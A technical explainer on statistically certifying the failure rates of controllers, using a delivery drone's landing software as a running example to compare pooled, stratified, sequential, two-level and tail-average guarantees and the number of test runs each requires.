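| Coverage given the condition | Condition | Calibration data and outcome |
| Coverage given both | Calibration data and condition | Outcome |

A certificate with a level ε and a confidence parameter β belongs in the second row. Vovk proved that split conformal prediction gives this kind of guarantee automatically, but the method must be modified to give a guarantee for each category.

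His spam filter shows why a better β does not help with a bad condition. With 999 calibration messages and a nominal error rate of 5%, his formula gives 95% confidence that the true overall rate is at most about 6.2%. Ten times as many messages would lower this limit to about 5.4%. But the error rate for spam was 9% because the filter used one threshold for two kinds of message. That rate was an average over eight random divisions of the data, so it was not due to an unlucky sample, and more messages in the same proportions would leave it roughly unchanged.

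The method of Gibbs and colleagues has the opposite limitation. It guarantees coverage for each group on average over calibration sets, but gives no formal confidence for the particular set in use. In their simulations, coverage still stayed close to the target. Jung and colleagues (2023) used ordinary quantile regression and proved a bound given both the group and the calibration data. The error in their bound shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the amount of data. In the simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage from ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of the target when the number of adjustable contributions was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration points.

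If the groups do not overlap, the engineer can combine the two guarantees by treating the landings in each group as a separate sample and applying the binomial formula to each.

### How far the comparison with controllers goes

The arithmetic is the same for a landing that violates the safety requirement as for a range that misses the true value, and the short proof about sets of weight δ applies to both. The argument about scattered wind speeds also applies to both, as long as the engineer can only observe landings in whatever weather occurs.

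But a drone maker can often choose the conditions she tests, whereas in conformal prediction they usually arrive by chance, like patients at a clinic. With a good simulator or an icing wind tunnel, she can hold the wind at 12 m/s, the temperature at −5°C and the parcel at 2 kg, and repeat the landing as often as she likes. If 299 such landings all succeed, she can certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that exact condition is at most 1%, even though the condition has no weight in the mixture. The designers in Biannic and Boada-Bauxell's airliner competition did something similar when they simulated 2,000 landings with the crosswind fixed at 30 knots.

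This escapes the impossibility result for the conditions she tests, but infinitely many others remain untested. If the drone has a dangerous vibration only between 12.2 and 12.3 m/s, tests at 12 and 13 m/s will not reveal it. To fill the gaps, she has to assume that the failure rate changes gradually. She may have good physical reasons for this assumption, but it does not come from the test runs. The certificate also applies only to the simulator or wind tunnel, so she needs other evidence that real ice behaves the same way.

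The comparison is weaker for remedies. A predictor can always restore its coverage in ice by widening the range, if necessary to infinity. The wider range is less informative, but the change requires only one new number. A controller has no setting that reliably restores safety in this way. If the landing software fails in 60% of icy landings, reporting that figure correctly doesn't make any landing safer. To lower it, the maker has to improve the software, make the drone descend more slowly or prevent it from landing in ice. A slower descent uses more battery and may not prevent the failures, and the changed controller needs a new test.

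She could connect the two by letting the drone land only when the whole predicted range of touchdown speeds is below the safe limit. Wide ranges in ice would then make it refuse to land. But even a valid 95% guarantee for icy landings does not apply to the accepted landings alone. If the drone accepts a tenth of icy landings, up to half of those could have touchdown speeds outside the predicted range, because the 5% of icy landings that miss the range might all be in that tenth. To limit failures among accepted landings, the maker has to test the whole system, including its refusal rule, and count failures among those landings.

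## How is each condition certified separately, and how many runs does it take?

To certify each condition separately, an engineer runs one test per stratum and plans the tests so that all the results hold simultaneously with a stated confidence. For the drone, this takes about four times as many landings as a pooled test if the maker can choose the weather, and well over a hundred times as many if she has to wait for the right conditions.

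### The procedure

The engineer works through six steps:

1. Sort the operating conditions into strata before seeing any test data. (Strata picked out of the results need other methods.)
2. Set a level for each stratum, which is the highest failure rate she will accept there.
3. Divide the confidence parameter β among the strata.
4. Draw independent runs within each stratum, with everything else varying as it does in use.
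5. Calculate the exact binomial bound for each stratum from its own runs and its own share of β.
6. Report every stratum, including those that failed.

Dividing β matters because every test is another chance to draw an unlucky sample. If each of three tests had a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 14%. Giving each test a third of the 5% keeps that overall chance to at most 5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. A slightly less strict formula works for independent samples, but it would save the drone's maker only two landings per stratum.

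Three certificates at 1% also limit the average violation probability, V, to 1% at every depot, because V is a weighted average of the three failure rates. Unlike the pooled certificate, the separate certificates remain valid in an icy winter.

But each certificate is still an average within its stratum. Freezing rain makes up 1% of icy landings, so a 1% certificate for icing could hold even if the software crashed on every landing in freezing rain. Like the pooled bound, each certificate applies only to the distribution from which the maker draws her landings. She may choose that distribution herself, as Wu and colleagues do when they draw test states uniformly instead of in proportion to real use.

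In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) show why each failure rate needs to be computed from the right runs. They studied software that enhances inspection images before another program looks for defects, and they limited two failure rates to 15% each. The first is how often the detector misses most of a defect, counted only among images that have one. The second is how often it reports too much where there is no defect, counted among all images. Including clean images in the first rate would have lowered it simply because defects were rare. They also treat a rate with no observations as a failed test, which is the safe way to handle an empty stratum.

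Yang and Wang's certificates did not carry over to conditions outside the test. On defect types they had set aside for a separate check, the miss rate was between 81% and 90%.

### The cost for the drone

Suppose the maker wants the failure rate in each kind of weather to be at most 1%, with β = 5%. The table shows how many landings she needs if none fail.

| Test plan | Landings | What it certifies |
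|---|---|---|
| Pooled at 1% | 299 | V is at most 1% |
| Pooled at 1%, plus icing alone at 10% | 404 | V is at most 1%, and icing at most 10% |
| Three strata, weather chosen by the tester | 1,224 (408 each) | Each stratum is at most 1% |
| Pooled at 0.01% | 29,956 | Every set of conditions with a weight of 1% or more is at most 1% |
| Three strata, natural weather | About 40,800 | Each stratum is at most 1% |

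The 404 landings consist of 368 from the natural mixture and 36 in ice. This plan resembles the aviation rules that combine an average with a limit ten times as high. It requires only about a third more landings than the pooled test, and it would have revealed the landing software's failures within a few icy landings.

If the maker cannot produce icing in a wind tunnel or a good simulator, she has to wait for it. Only one landing in a hundred is icy, so collecting 408 icy landings takes about 40,800 landings in all, give or take 2,000. By then she also has about 36,700 calm landings and 3,700 gusty ones, far more than she needs.

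She could instead tighten the pooled bound to 0.01%. That limits the failure rate to 1% in icing and in every other set of conditions that makes up at least a hundredth of the mixture, and she doesn't need to list the strata or record the weather.

The tightened pooled test and the natural-weather test need similar numbers of landings because both depend on how many icy landings turn up. A sample of 29,956 landings includes about 300 icy ones, roughly what a 1% certificate for a single stratum requires. The natural-weather test needs 408 icy landings because it allots only a third of β to icing. The maker can remove most of this difference by dividing β unevenly. The calm and gusty strata have thousands of landings, so they need almost none of β, and icing can have nearly the whole 5%. She then needs 299 icy landings, or about 29,900 landings in all.

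The tightened pooled test has a serious weakness: a drone can fail it because of failures in common conditions, even when their rate is acceptable. The drone fails in 0.1% of calm landings, a tenth of the maker's limit, but these failures alone add 0.09% to V, nine times what the test allows. Even if she fixed the icing problem completely, 29,956 landings would include about 40 failures in calm air and gusts. Separate certificates avoid this problem because each stratum only has to meet its own level.

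The tests need to allow for some failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the software has a 66% chance of completing 408 calm landings without a failure. In gusts, where it fails 0.5% of the time, the chance is only 13%. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 408 landings to 603. For about an 80% chance of certifying the software in gusts, the maker should plan about 3,000 gusty landings and allow up to 18 failures. The minimum is 408 landings, and the number needed in practice depends on how far the failure rate is below the limit.

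### A published set of certificates

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to learned controllers that a buyer can run but not inspect. Most of its experiments test each controller under nine combinations of sensor and movement noise in a simulated robot, with 10,000 runs per combination. A run fails if the robot does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. The paper allows a failure rate of 5% and divides a total β of 10% equally among the nine conditions.

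A controller that steered a robot to a goal failed in about 3% of runs without sensor noise and passed all three tests in that condition. It failed in 39% to 40% of runs with moderate noise and 67% to 68% with strong noise. If only 2% of runs had moderate noise and the rest had none, the average failure rate would be about 3.6%, within the 5% limit. Testing each noise level separately reveals the failures that this average would hide.

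Another result shows how dividing β can prevent certification. A controller for a four-legged robot failed in 4.64% of its runs in one condition, which is below the limit, but the upper bound was 5.14%, so GS and colleagues did not certify it. If they had tested only that condition and used the full β of 10%, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

Their 10% covers nine conditions for one controller and one type of noise. They tested four controllers, so a buyer choosing whichever one passes would have to divide β among 36 results, nine for each controller. Yang and Wang state the same restriction for their certificates. Their main method passed in one of five training repetitions, and they do not select that version for use.

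### Designing and certifying with the same scenarios

So far the maker has tested a frozen controller. If she instead uses the scenario approach and draws scenarios from each stratum, she can still get a separate guarantee for each stratum by applying the scenario theorem to one at a time.

Suppose she holds the calm and gusty scenarios fixed, so that they are ordinary constraints and only the icy scenarios are random. The problem is still convex and has d decision variables, so Campi and Garatti's theorem limits the chance that the failure rate in ice exceeds its level. The limit is the same for every set of calm and gusty scenarios, so it also holds when those are random. She repeats the argument for the other two strata and adds the three limits. *Distributed constrained optimization and consensus in uncertain networks via proximal minimization* (2016) uses the same argument for a network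 of decision-makers who must agree on one solution without sharing their data.

The drawback is that she pays for d in every stratum, because the theorem has to allow for up to d icy scenarios that hold the design in place, and likewise for calm and gusty ones. For d = 10, ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, the simple formula from the first section gives:

- pooled: 200 × (ln 1,000 + 10), or 3,382 scenarios
- each of three strata: 200 × (ln 3,000 + 10), or 3,602 scenarios

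The three strata need 10,806 scenarios in all. Dividing β by three adds 220 to each stratum, while the ten variables account for 2,000. The exact tail formula lowers the figures to about 2,260 pooled and 2,430 per stratum, but the ratio is similar. If the maker froze the design and tested it on fresh landings, she would need 797 landings per stratum, all without a violation, at the same β. Using the same data for both design and certification is therefore attractive mainly when scenarios are easy to obtain.

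The method also overstates how many runs she needs. At most d scenarios determine the design across the whole problem, so the three strata cannot have d each. But nobody knows in advance how these scenarios will be split among the strata, so the stratum-by-stratum bound, which the 2016 paper calls "naive", assumes d in each.

*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by bounding all the risks together, which rules out combinations where every risk is at its worst. The theory covers a decision that must meet several criteria, each with its own dataset. The drone's strata fit if each draw contains one calm, one gusty and one icy landing, and each criterion applies only to its own landing. The problem need not be convex, but the design method must keep its answer when new scenarios confirm it and change its answer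 when they contradict it. The engineer calculates the most accurate bounds after solving the problem, from the data that determined the solution.

A condition can also need fewer samples when it depends on only some of the design variables. In *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari give each requirement its own samples, violation level and confidence. They show that the number of samples a requirement needs depends on its support rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it restricts the design. Suppose the drone has a separate icing mode, and only three of the drone's ten settings affect icy landings. Replacing 10 with 3 in the simple formula reduces the number of icy scenarios from 3,602 to 2,202.

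Schildbach and colleagues also explain that merging the requirements is wasteful because the design must then satisfy all of them together at the strictest level any of them needs. A maker who wanted 0.1% in calm air and 1% in ice would have to meet 0.1% for both.

### Where to spend the runs

If the maker can choose the weather for each landing, she also has to decide how to divide the landings among the strata. The best division depends on whether she wants to estimate the average failure rate or bound the failure rate in the worst stratum.

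For the average, the classic answer comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The number of runs in stratum k should be proportional to

p_k √(v_k(1 − v_k))

The square root measures how much the result varies between runs in that stratum. A stratum gets more runs if it is more common or its results vary more. For the drone's failure rates and a total of 1,224 landings, the rule assigns 877 to calm air, 196 to gusts and 151 to icing. These landings give an estimate of V about as precise as 5,700 landings drawn at random from the mixture would.

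The maker first has to guess the failure rates, for instance from a small pilot test. The rule also assigns few landings to a rare stratum once she believes it is fairly safe. If a software update lowered the failure rate in ice to 0.5%, icing would get only 24 of the 1,224 landings. Even if all 24 succeeded, that would show only that the failure rate in ice is at most about 16%. Any remaining error in the estimated rate for ice would hardly affect V, so a method that minimizes the uncertainty in V does little to reduce it.

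To limit the violation rate in the worst stratum, the number of runs in each stratum should depend on its level, not its weight. If every stratum has the same level, icing needs as many landings as calm air, even though calm air is ninety times as common. A stratum with a 10% level needs about a tenth as many runs as one with a 1% level.

Runs can also differ in price. For clean tests, the total cost is lowest when each stratum's share of β is roughly proportional to the price of one of its runs divided by its level. Suppose an icy landing in a wind tunnel costs 18 times as much as a calm or gusty one. Giving icing nine-tenths of β cuts the number of icy landings from 408 to 309 and raises the number of calm and gusty ones from 408 to 597 each, which lowers the total cost by about 17%.

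### Testing one run at a time

The exact binomial bound assumes that the maker fixes the number of runs beforehand. If she checked the bound after every landing and stopped as soon as it was low enough, the chance of a false certificate would be higher than β. Sequential tests let her check as often as she likes.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses such a test while a robot is operating to learn how large a safety margin the robot needs. A score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 1 + λε, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − ε), where λ is a number chosen in advance. If the true failure rate is ε or higher, the score cannot rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/β is then at most β, so a score that high justifies certifying that the failure rate is below ε.

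In their example, ε is 10%, β is 5% and λ is ½. A success multiplies the score by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55, so the score passes 20 after 62 successes in a row. The zero-failure rule needs only 29. With λ at its maximum, the sequential test also needs only 29, but a single failure then sets the score to zero permanently.

For one of the drone's three strata at ε = 1%, the score has to reach 60. With λ = ½, this takes 821 successes in a row, about twice as many as the fixed test, but a failure only adds 137 to the number of successes needed instead of ruining the test. In gusts, where the software fails 0.5% of the time, the maker would need about 2,650 landings on average, and she would not have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. In ice, the score would drop sharply within a few landings, and she could stop and use the rest of her budget elsewhere.

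Trakas and colleagues study a robot whose behavior keeps changing, so a certificate shows only that the risk was low enough at some time in the past. They add a buffer in case the risk has risen since. A frozen controller tested in a fixed stratum has a constant failure rate, so it needs no buffer. If the maker patches the software, though, testing has to start again from a score of 1.

The maker can also save runs by testing the strata in a fixed order, each with the full β of 5%, and stopping at the first failure. She might test calm air first, then gusts, then icing. She can issue a false certificate only if she passes the first stratum in the order that is truly over its limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Three clean tests therefore take 299 landings each, or 897 in all, instead of 1,224. But a failure in gusts leaves icing without a certificate, even if icing would have passed.

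Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, compared testing in a fixed order with dividing β. They had twelve possible cutoffs for selecting recorded robot runs to train a controller, and wanted to certify that the selection contained few unsafe runs. On one robot task, testing in a fixed order produced a certificate 65% of the time, and dividing β did so 30% of the time. On another task, the figures were 51% and 30%. Their cutoffs have a natural order, from the most cautious selection to the least, and the advantage would be smaller for strata with no clear order.

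### Testing only the hardest edge

Sometimes an engineer knows that failure never becomes less likely as a condition gets more severe. If the drone's failure rate never falls as the wind rises, a certificate at 15 m/s also covers every lower wind speed, including speeds that separate tests would have skipped. The maker then needs only one test of 299 clean landings with the wind held at 15 m/s, instead of one test for each wind class.

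With two conditions, she would test the hardest corner, such as the strongest wind with the heaviest parcel. If she isn't sure whether heavy or light parcels are harder to land in wind, she can test both corners, using half of β for each, which takes 368 landings per corner. This assumes that parcels of intermediate weight are no harder to land than the harder of the two.

The assumption has to come from physics or earlier evidence, and it can be wrong even when it seems obvious. One controller that GS and colleagues tested for their four-legged robot failed in 80.9% of runs without added noise and in 74.5% with the strongest disturbance in that test. With 10,000 runs in each condition, chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The controller was unsafe in both conditions, but testing it only with the strongest disturbance would have understated its failure rate without noise.

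A few landings at intermediate wind speeds are a useful check, but they cannot prove that the failure rate rises steadily.

### Too many strata

An average within a stratum can hide failures, and smaller strata reduce this risk. But they also require many more runs, mainly because each stratum needs its own test. Dividing β more finely adds few runs.

Suppose the maker combines three kinds of weather with four parcel weights and five landing sites, giving 60 strata. Each stratum needs 706 clean landings instead of 408, so the total rises from 1,224 to 42,360 if she can set every condition. In natural use, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 landings would take about seven million landings to yield its 706.

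More tests also mean more chances to fail by bad luck. A controller with a failure rate of 0.1% in every stratum has about a 49% chance of completing 706 landings without a failure, and practically no chance of doing so in all 60 strata. The maker would have to allow some failures in each test, which requires still more landings. It therefore makes sense to split a stratum only where there is reason to expect different failure rates within it, as with freezing rain and ordinary icing.

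### Passing by luck

β limits the chance that a test both passes and is wrong. If a stratum rarely passes, this chance can be small even when every pass is wrong, so a small β does not mean that most certificates are true.

Haroon and Fleming measured how often this happened. They required that at most 25% of the selected runs be unsafe, with β = 10%, and checked this by labeling a random sample of 200 recorded runs. They redrew the sample thousands of times for each robot task. The table shows how often they obtained a certificate and how many certificates were false.

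| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | Under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |

Every certificate issued for PointGoal2 was false, but the guarantee still held because false certificates occurred in only about 5% of draws and β allowed 10%. These certificates are about the training data rather than a controller, but the same reasoning applies to any test of this kind.

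Suppose 100 makers each test their landing software in ice with 408 landings. Ten systems have a failure rate of 0.1%, and the other 90 have a rate of 1.1%, just above the limit. About seven of the good systems and one of the bad ones would pass, so about one certificate in eight would be false. If all 100 systems had a rate of 1.1%, about one would still pass, and its certificate would be false.

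Haroon and Fleming show that the share of certificates that are false is at most β divided by the probability of passing. For PointGoal1, this limit is 10%/65%, or about 15%. For PointGoal2, it is more than 100%, so it is uninformative.

A maker with only one set of test data has to estimate the probability of passing from that data. When Haroon and Fleming did this, the resulting limit was correct in all 24 cases where at least one draw in ten produced a certificate, but in only one of the 16 cases where certificates were rarer. A sample that passes by luck makes the controller look better than it is, so the estimate is too optimistic when certificates are rare and the maker most needs a warning.

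A better safeguard is for the maker to check the record of attempts. If a stratum passed after several earlier versions had failed, or if similar controllers usually fail there, the maker should repeat the test with fresh runs. A system with a failure rate of 1.1% that passed once has about a 1% chance of passing a second test of 408 landings.

### When a stratum fails

If icing fails its test, the maker can improve the software and test it again on new landings, or exclude icing from the conditions in which the drone may land. GS and colleagues take the second approach, using the conditions that passed to define a safe operating range. The certificates for calm air and gusts remain valid, because neither depends on how often the drone meets ice. But excluding icing protects the drone only if the system recognizes ice in time.

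Suppose an ice sensor detects nine out of ten icy conditions, and the drone refuses to land in those. The average failure rate among the remaining landings is then 0.20%. But the drone still attempts a tenth of the icy landings and fails in 60% of those, so it crashes in 6% of icy conditions. To bring that figure down to 1%, the sensor could miss no more than about one icy condition in 60.

The sensor therefore needs its own certificate. If the maker assumes that every missed icy landing ends in a crash, the sensor may miss at most 1% of icy conditions. To show this, she needs 408 icy approaches without a miss, as many as she needed to certify the landing software in ice. The sensor tests may be cheaper because she can run them without landing a drone, but she still has to test in ice even if she excludes icing. She also has to count false alarms. If the sensor wrongly reports ice in 2% of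 calm and gusty conditions, the drone refuses twice as many safe landings as icy ones.

Some conditions are hard for the system to recognize because they affect the sensors it relies on. In GS and colleagues' goal-reaching test, the controller was safe without sensor noise but unsafe with it. To stay within its certified range, the robot would have to detect the noise from readings that already contain it, or use a separate sensor.

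The warning also has to come while there is still a safe alternative, unlike the last-moment alerts in some of the Tesla crashes. A warning before the drone takes off only delays a parcel. Once the drone is above the landing pad, a warning helps only if there is enough battery left to reach a pad without ice. The maker has to include that diversion in her tests.

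## What can be guaranteed between the average and every single condition?

An engineer can guarantee more than a low average without listing strata or covering every exact condition. She can bound how many conditions have a high failure rate, how strongly failures cluster, how often the controller fails in the worst share of conditions, or how far the average can rise when the mix of conditions changes. Most of these guarantees need repeated runs in the same condition, which ordinary test logs lack.

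The table compares the drone's landing software with the second system described earlier, which has the same V but fails equally often in every kind of weather. Here, calm air, gusts and icing count as the only conditions.

| Measure | Fails mostly in ice | Fails equally everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation probability, V | 0.735% | 0.735% |
| Share of conditions, by weight, with a failure rate above 10% | 1% | 0% |
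| Chance that a failed landing fails again in the same condition | 49% | 0.735% |
| Average failure rate in the worst 1% of conditions | 60% | 0.735% |
| Highest V if no kind of weather becomes more than three times as common | 2.0% | 0.735% |

### Limiting the share of bad conditions

The average already puts a weak limit on how many conditions can fail often. If a share q of the conditions had failure rates above a threshold τ, they would add more than qτ to V, so q can be at most V/τ. Under a 1% certificate, at most 10% of the conditions can have a failure rate above 10%.

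A two-level certificate can lower this limit. The engineer draws conditions at random from the mixture, runs the controller many times in each, and bounds the share of all conditions whose failure rate v(c) exceeds the threshold. She has to allow for error both from sampling only some of the conditions and from observing a limited number of runs in each.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, combine the two errors in one guarantee. In one of their tests, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in weather that varies between environments. They use sample flights in each environment to estimate a range for the probability of every possible movement, then calculate the drone's success rate under the worst values in those ranges. This gives a lower bound on the drone's success rate in that environment,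 and the bound is wrong with probability at most γ.

With 300 environments and γ set to 1 in 10,000, the chance that all 300 bounds are correct could be as low as 97%, which is not enough for a certificate with 99% confidence. But the chance that at least 299 are correct is above 99.9%. The theorem therefore counts a few environments as failures in advance, without identifying which ones, and applies Campi and Garatti's result on discarded scenarios.

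With a million simulated flights in each environment, they certified that the drone succeeds at least 71% of the time in all but 2.7% of environments. When they tested it in 1,000 new environments, its success rate fell below 71% in 0.3% of them. The 2.7% limit would have been about 1.5% if they had known the true success rate in each of the 300 environments.

The 71% came from the worst of the 300 environments. Ignoring the ten worst would give a higher success rate but raise the limit on the share of exceptions to 7.5%.

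The share of exceptions means little without the certified success rate. In another test, a vehicle had to reach a goal while communicating over two unreliable channels. One training method produced a controller with a certified success rate of 78%, and another produced one with a rate of 0.02%. Both certificates allowed exceptions in 2.7% of environments, because that figure depends on the number of environments and the chosen confidence, not on the quality of the controller.

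The 2024 method needs a model with a finite number of states and known possible movements. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. For tasks that end in success or failure, they count the successes in repeated runs and apply the exact binomial bound to each condition. The approach also works for neural networks that control continuous movements.

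One experiment sampled 200 versions of a simple navigation task, in which an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, and ran each 1,000 times. With the same number of runs, the newer method gave tighter limits than the 2024 method, and its advantage grew on a larger map. The 2024 method has to divide its confidence among all the possible movements, so its limits become looser as the model grows.

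A shorter argument gives an even tighter limit. Suppose the engineer fixes the threshold beforehand and flags every sampled condition whose upper bound on v(c) is above it. A truly bad condition escapes the flag with probability at most γ. If a share q of conditions is bad, each draw therefore has at least a q(1 − γ) chance of producing a flag. The draws are independent, so she can calculate the exact binomial bound u on the frequency of flags, and then

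q ≤ u/(1 − γ)

For 200 conditions with no flags, 99% confidence and γ = 1 in 10,000, this gives a limit of 2.3%, while the formula in the 2026 paper gives about 7%. With the shorter argument, γ does not have to be small, because a γ of 5% raises the limit by only about a twentieth.

### What the two-level certificate costs

Suppose the drone's maker wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of conditions have a failure rate above 10%. With γ = 5%, she needs 29 landings in each of 314 conditions, 9,106 in total, all without a failure. A pooled bound of 0.1% would imply the same limit through V/τ, and establishing that bound takes only 2,995 landings without a failure.

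The two-level test is still better if new conditions are hard to set up and landings are easy to repeat, because it needs 314 conditions instead of 2,995. It is also less affected by occasional failures in ordinary weather, which would quickly cause a pooled test at 0.1% to fail.

For the landing software that fails in ice, the maker could draw 300 conditions, make 46 landings in each, and flag any condition with two or more failures. She would typically flag three icy conditions and one other by chance. These 13,800 landings would let her certify that at most about 3.2% of conditions have a failure rate above 10%. The true share is 1%. The pooled bound of 0.90% from the earlier test guarantees only that the share is at most 9%.

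The certificate does not limit failures within the permitted 3.2%. Icing makes up 1% of the mixture, so the software could fail in every icy landing without making the certificate false. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the risk scenario guarantees leave can be undesirable in some safety-critical uses, which is one reason researchers look for guarantees without it.

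The maker also cannot treat the 13,800 landings as independent evidence about V. There is a 5% chance that none of her 300 conditions is icy. She would then see about 19 failures, and the binomial formula would give an upper bound of 0.2% on V, although V is 0.735%. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues explain that a guarantee about the next run requires a fresh condition for every run, because repeated runs under the same conditions give too much weight to the conditions that happened to be drawn.

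They recommend guarantees about the next run when even one failure is unacceptable, such as in medical decisions. A limit on the share of bad conditions suits a machine that keeps working in one place, such as a warehouse robot whose owner cares about its long-run performance.

### Running a condition twice

Two runs in each condition are enough to measure how strongly failures cluster. If the runs have nothing in common except the condition, both fail with probability v(c)². The share of pairs in which both runs fail is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean of v(c)² over the mixture. For the landing software, this mean is

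0.9 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.6² ≈ 0.0036

The maker would expect about 36 double failures in 10,000 pairs of landings, compared with about 0.5 if the software failed equally often in all weather.

Dividing 0.0036 by V gives 49%, the chance that after one landing fails, a second landing in the same condition also fails. This is an average of the conditions' failure rates, weighted by each condition's share of all failures, so at least one condition must have a failure rate of 49% or more. The maker can learn this without knowing that ice is the cause.

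The test needs few extra landings because a pair counts only if both landings fail, so she repeats a landing only after a failure. In a test of 10,000 landings, she would repeat about 74, and about 36 of those repeats would fail. If the system failed equally often in every condition, the chance of three or more failed repeats would be only about 2%.

Repeating a run also reveals differences that no log of single runs can show, such as whether a system fails at random or at a scattered set of exact wind speeds. If the maker repeats each failed landing at exactly the same wind speed, a system that fails at random will almost always succeed, while one that fails at specific speeds will always fail again.

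The idea comes from work on prediction ranges. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) studies data with at least two outcomes for the same condition. Its method takes the smaller of two prediction errors from the same condition and sets the margin so that this smaller error exceeds the margin in at most a share α² of pairs. This limits the average squared miss rate across conditions to α².

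In one simulation, they aimed for a miss rate of 20%, so the mean square of the miss rate should have been at most 0.04. The outcomes varied much more in one part of the input range than in the rest. Ordinary calibration missed 20% of the time on average, but the mean square was 0.111. Their method lowered it to 0.041, which is within simulation error of the target, by widening the prediction ranges until the average miss rate was only 10%. When they scaled the errors to the local variability before calibrating, ordinary calibration already came close to the target and the new method changed little.

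### From the average toward the worst condition

Lee and Ren place such guarantees on a scale, which they call Lᵏ coverage. For a controller, the corresponding requirement is

(mean of v(c)ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ ε

With k = 1, this is a bound on the average. As k grows, the left-hand side approaches the highest failure rate in any condition. The requirement also limits the share of conditions with a failure rate of τ or more to (ε/τ)ᵏ. For ε = 10% and τ = 20%, that share is at most 50% with k = 1, 25% with k = 2 and 12.5% with k = 3.

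Most prediction data contain no exact repeats, so Lee and Ren create approximate ones. They draw neighborhoods of conditions at random, assign two data points to each, and give more weight to points near the center. If the neighborhoods are too small, many pairs contain little information.

A drone maker who can repeat conditions exactly can use double failures for a certificate. If none of 10,000 pairs fails twice, she can be 95% confident that the mean of v(c)² is at most 0.03%. Any set of conditions with weight p then has a failure rate of at most

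√(0.0003/p)

The formula holds because the square of a set's average failure rate is no larger than the average of the squared failure rates within the set. For a set with a weight of 1%, the ceiling is 17%, compared with 100% under a 1% certificate on V. With the 36 double failures expected for the landing software, the ceiling for icing would be 69%, not far above the true rate of 60%.

The protection does not extend to very rare conditions. After 10,000 pairs without a double failure, a condition with a weight below 0.03% could still fail every time. Stricter guarantees also quickly require many more landings. To certify ε = 1% with k = 2, the maker needs 29,956 pairs without a double failure, the same number as for a pooled bound of 0.01%, although the pairs may include single failures. With k = 3, she would need about three million groups of three landings. Lee and colleagues consider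 k = 2 the practical choice for prediction, as do Lee and Ren.

The condition has to stay the same between the two runs, or the controller will look better than it is. If ice lasted until the second landing only half the time, the expected number of double failures would drop from 36 to about 18. The controller can also look worse than it is if the first crash damages a sensor or a simulator reuses the same random gusts, because the second landing may then fail for reasons unrelated to the condition.

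### The average over the worst conditions

Conditional value at risk, or the tail average, is the average loss in the worst share δ of cases. It is a common measure of rare but serious losses, but it gives no information beyond V if each case is a single landing that either passes or fails.

To see why, give each failure a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0. If V is below δ, the worst share δ contains all the failures and some successes, so its average loss is V/δ. If V is δ or more, it contains only failures and its average loss is 1. The tail average is therefore

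min(1, V/δ)

This is the earlier ceiling on a stratum's failure rate, with δ in place of the weight. For δ = 1%, it is 73.5% for both landing systems. As long as V is below δ, training a controller to minimize this tail average is the same as training it to minimize V.

The result is different if she calculates the tail average from the failure rates v(c), ranking the conditions from worst to best and averaging v(c) over the worst share δ. For the worst 1% of conditions, the average is 60% for the landing software and 0.735% for the system that fails equally everywhere. For the worst 10%, which for the landing software consists of icing and gusts, the averages are 6.5% and 0.735%.

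No set of conditions with a weight of δ or more can have a higher failure rate than this tail average. A limit on the tail average therefore applies to the failure rate of every group that large, including groups that nobody has named. Barber and colleagues showed how wide prediction ranges must be to give such a guarantee when each condition has only one outcome. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker describe training methods with a similar goal, which optimize performance over the worst share of environments.

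The maker's estimate of the tail average tends to be too high if she picks the worst conditions by their observed failure rates, because some of those conditions were merely unlucky. Suppose a system fails in 0.735% of landings in every condition, and she samples 300 conditions with 46 landings in each. The three worst conditions will typically show two or three failures each, or about 5%. More landings per condition reduce this exaggeration, but they do not help if the sample contains no icy conditions.

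The double-run test avoids the sorting because its ceiling applies to any set of conditions. If 10,000 pairs produce no double failure, the tail average for the worst 1% of conditions is at most 17%. But because this limit applies to an average, by itself it would still allow a condition with a weight of 0.1% to fail every time.

### A bound for many mixtures

The maker can also guarantee an upper limit on V for every mixture of conditions in a stated set, such as all depots where at most 3% of landings are icy. If she has named strata, she finds this limit by multiplying an upper bound on each stratum's failure rate by the stratum's weight, adding the products, and taking the highest total that any allowed weights give.

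If she allows all possible weights, the total is highest when all the weight is on the worst stratum. A guarantee for all mixtures is therefore the same as a guarantee for the worst stratum, which for the landing software is 60%. In Lee and Ren's version for exact conditions, a bound under every possible reweighting is equivalent to a bound for almost every condition.

Limiting the mixtures can give a more useful figure. If no kind of weather becomes more than three times as common, the worst mixture has 3% icing, 27% gusts and 70% calm air, and V rises to 2.0%. This is also the average failure rate in the worst third of conditions. In general, the tail average of v(c) for a share δ is the highest V possible when no condition becomes more than 1/δ times as common.

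Without strata or repeated runs, the maker can still bound V when the mix of conditions changes, because V grows at most by the largest factor by which any condition's weight increases. If no condition becomes more than three times as common, a 1% certificate becomes 3%. Icing is ten times as common at the mountain depot, so moving there raises the pooled bound from 0.90% to 9%.

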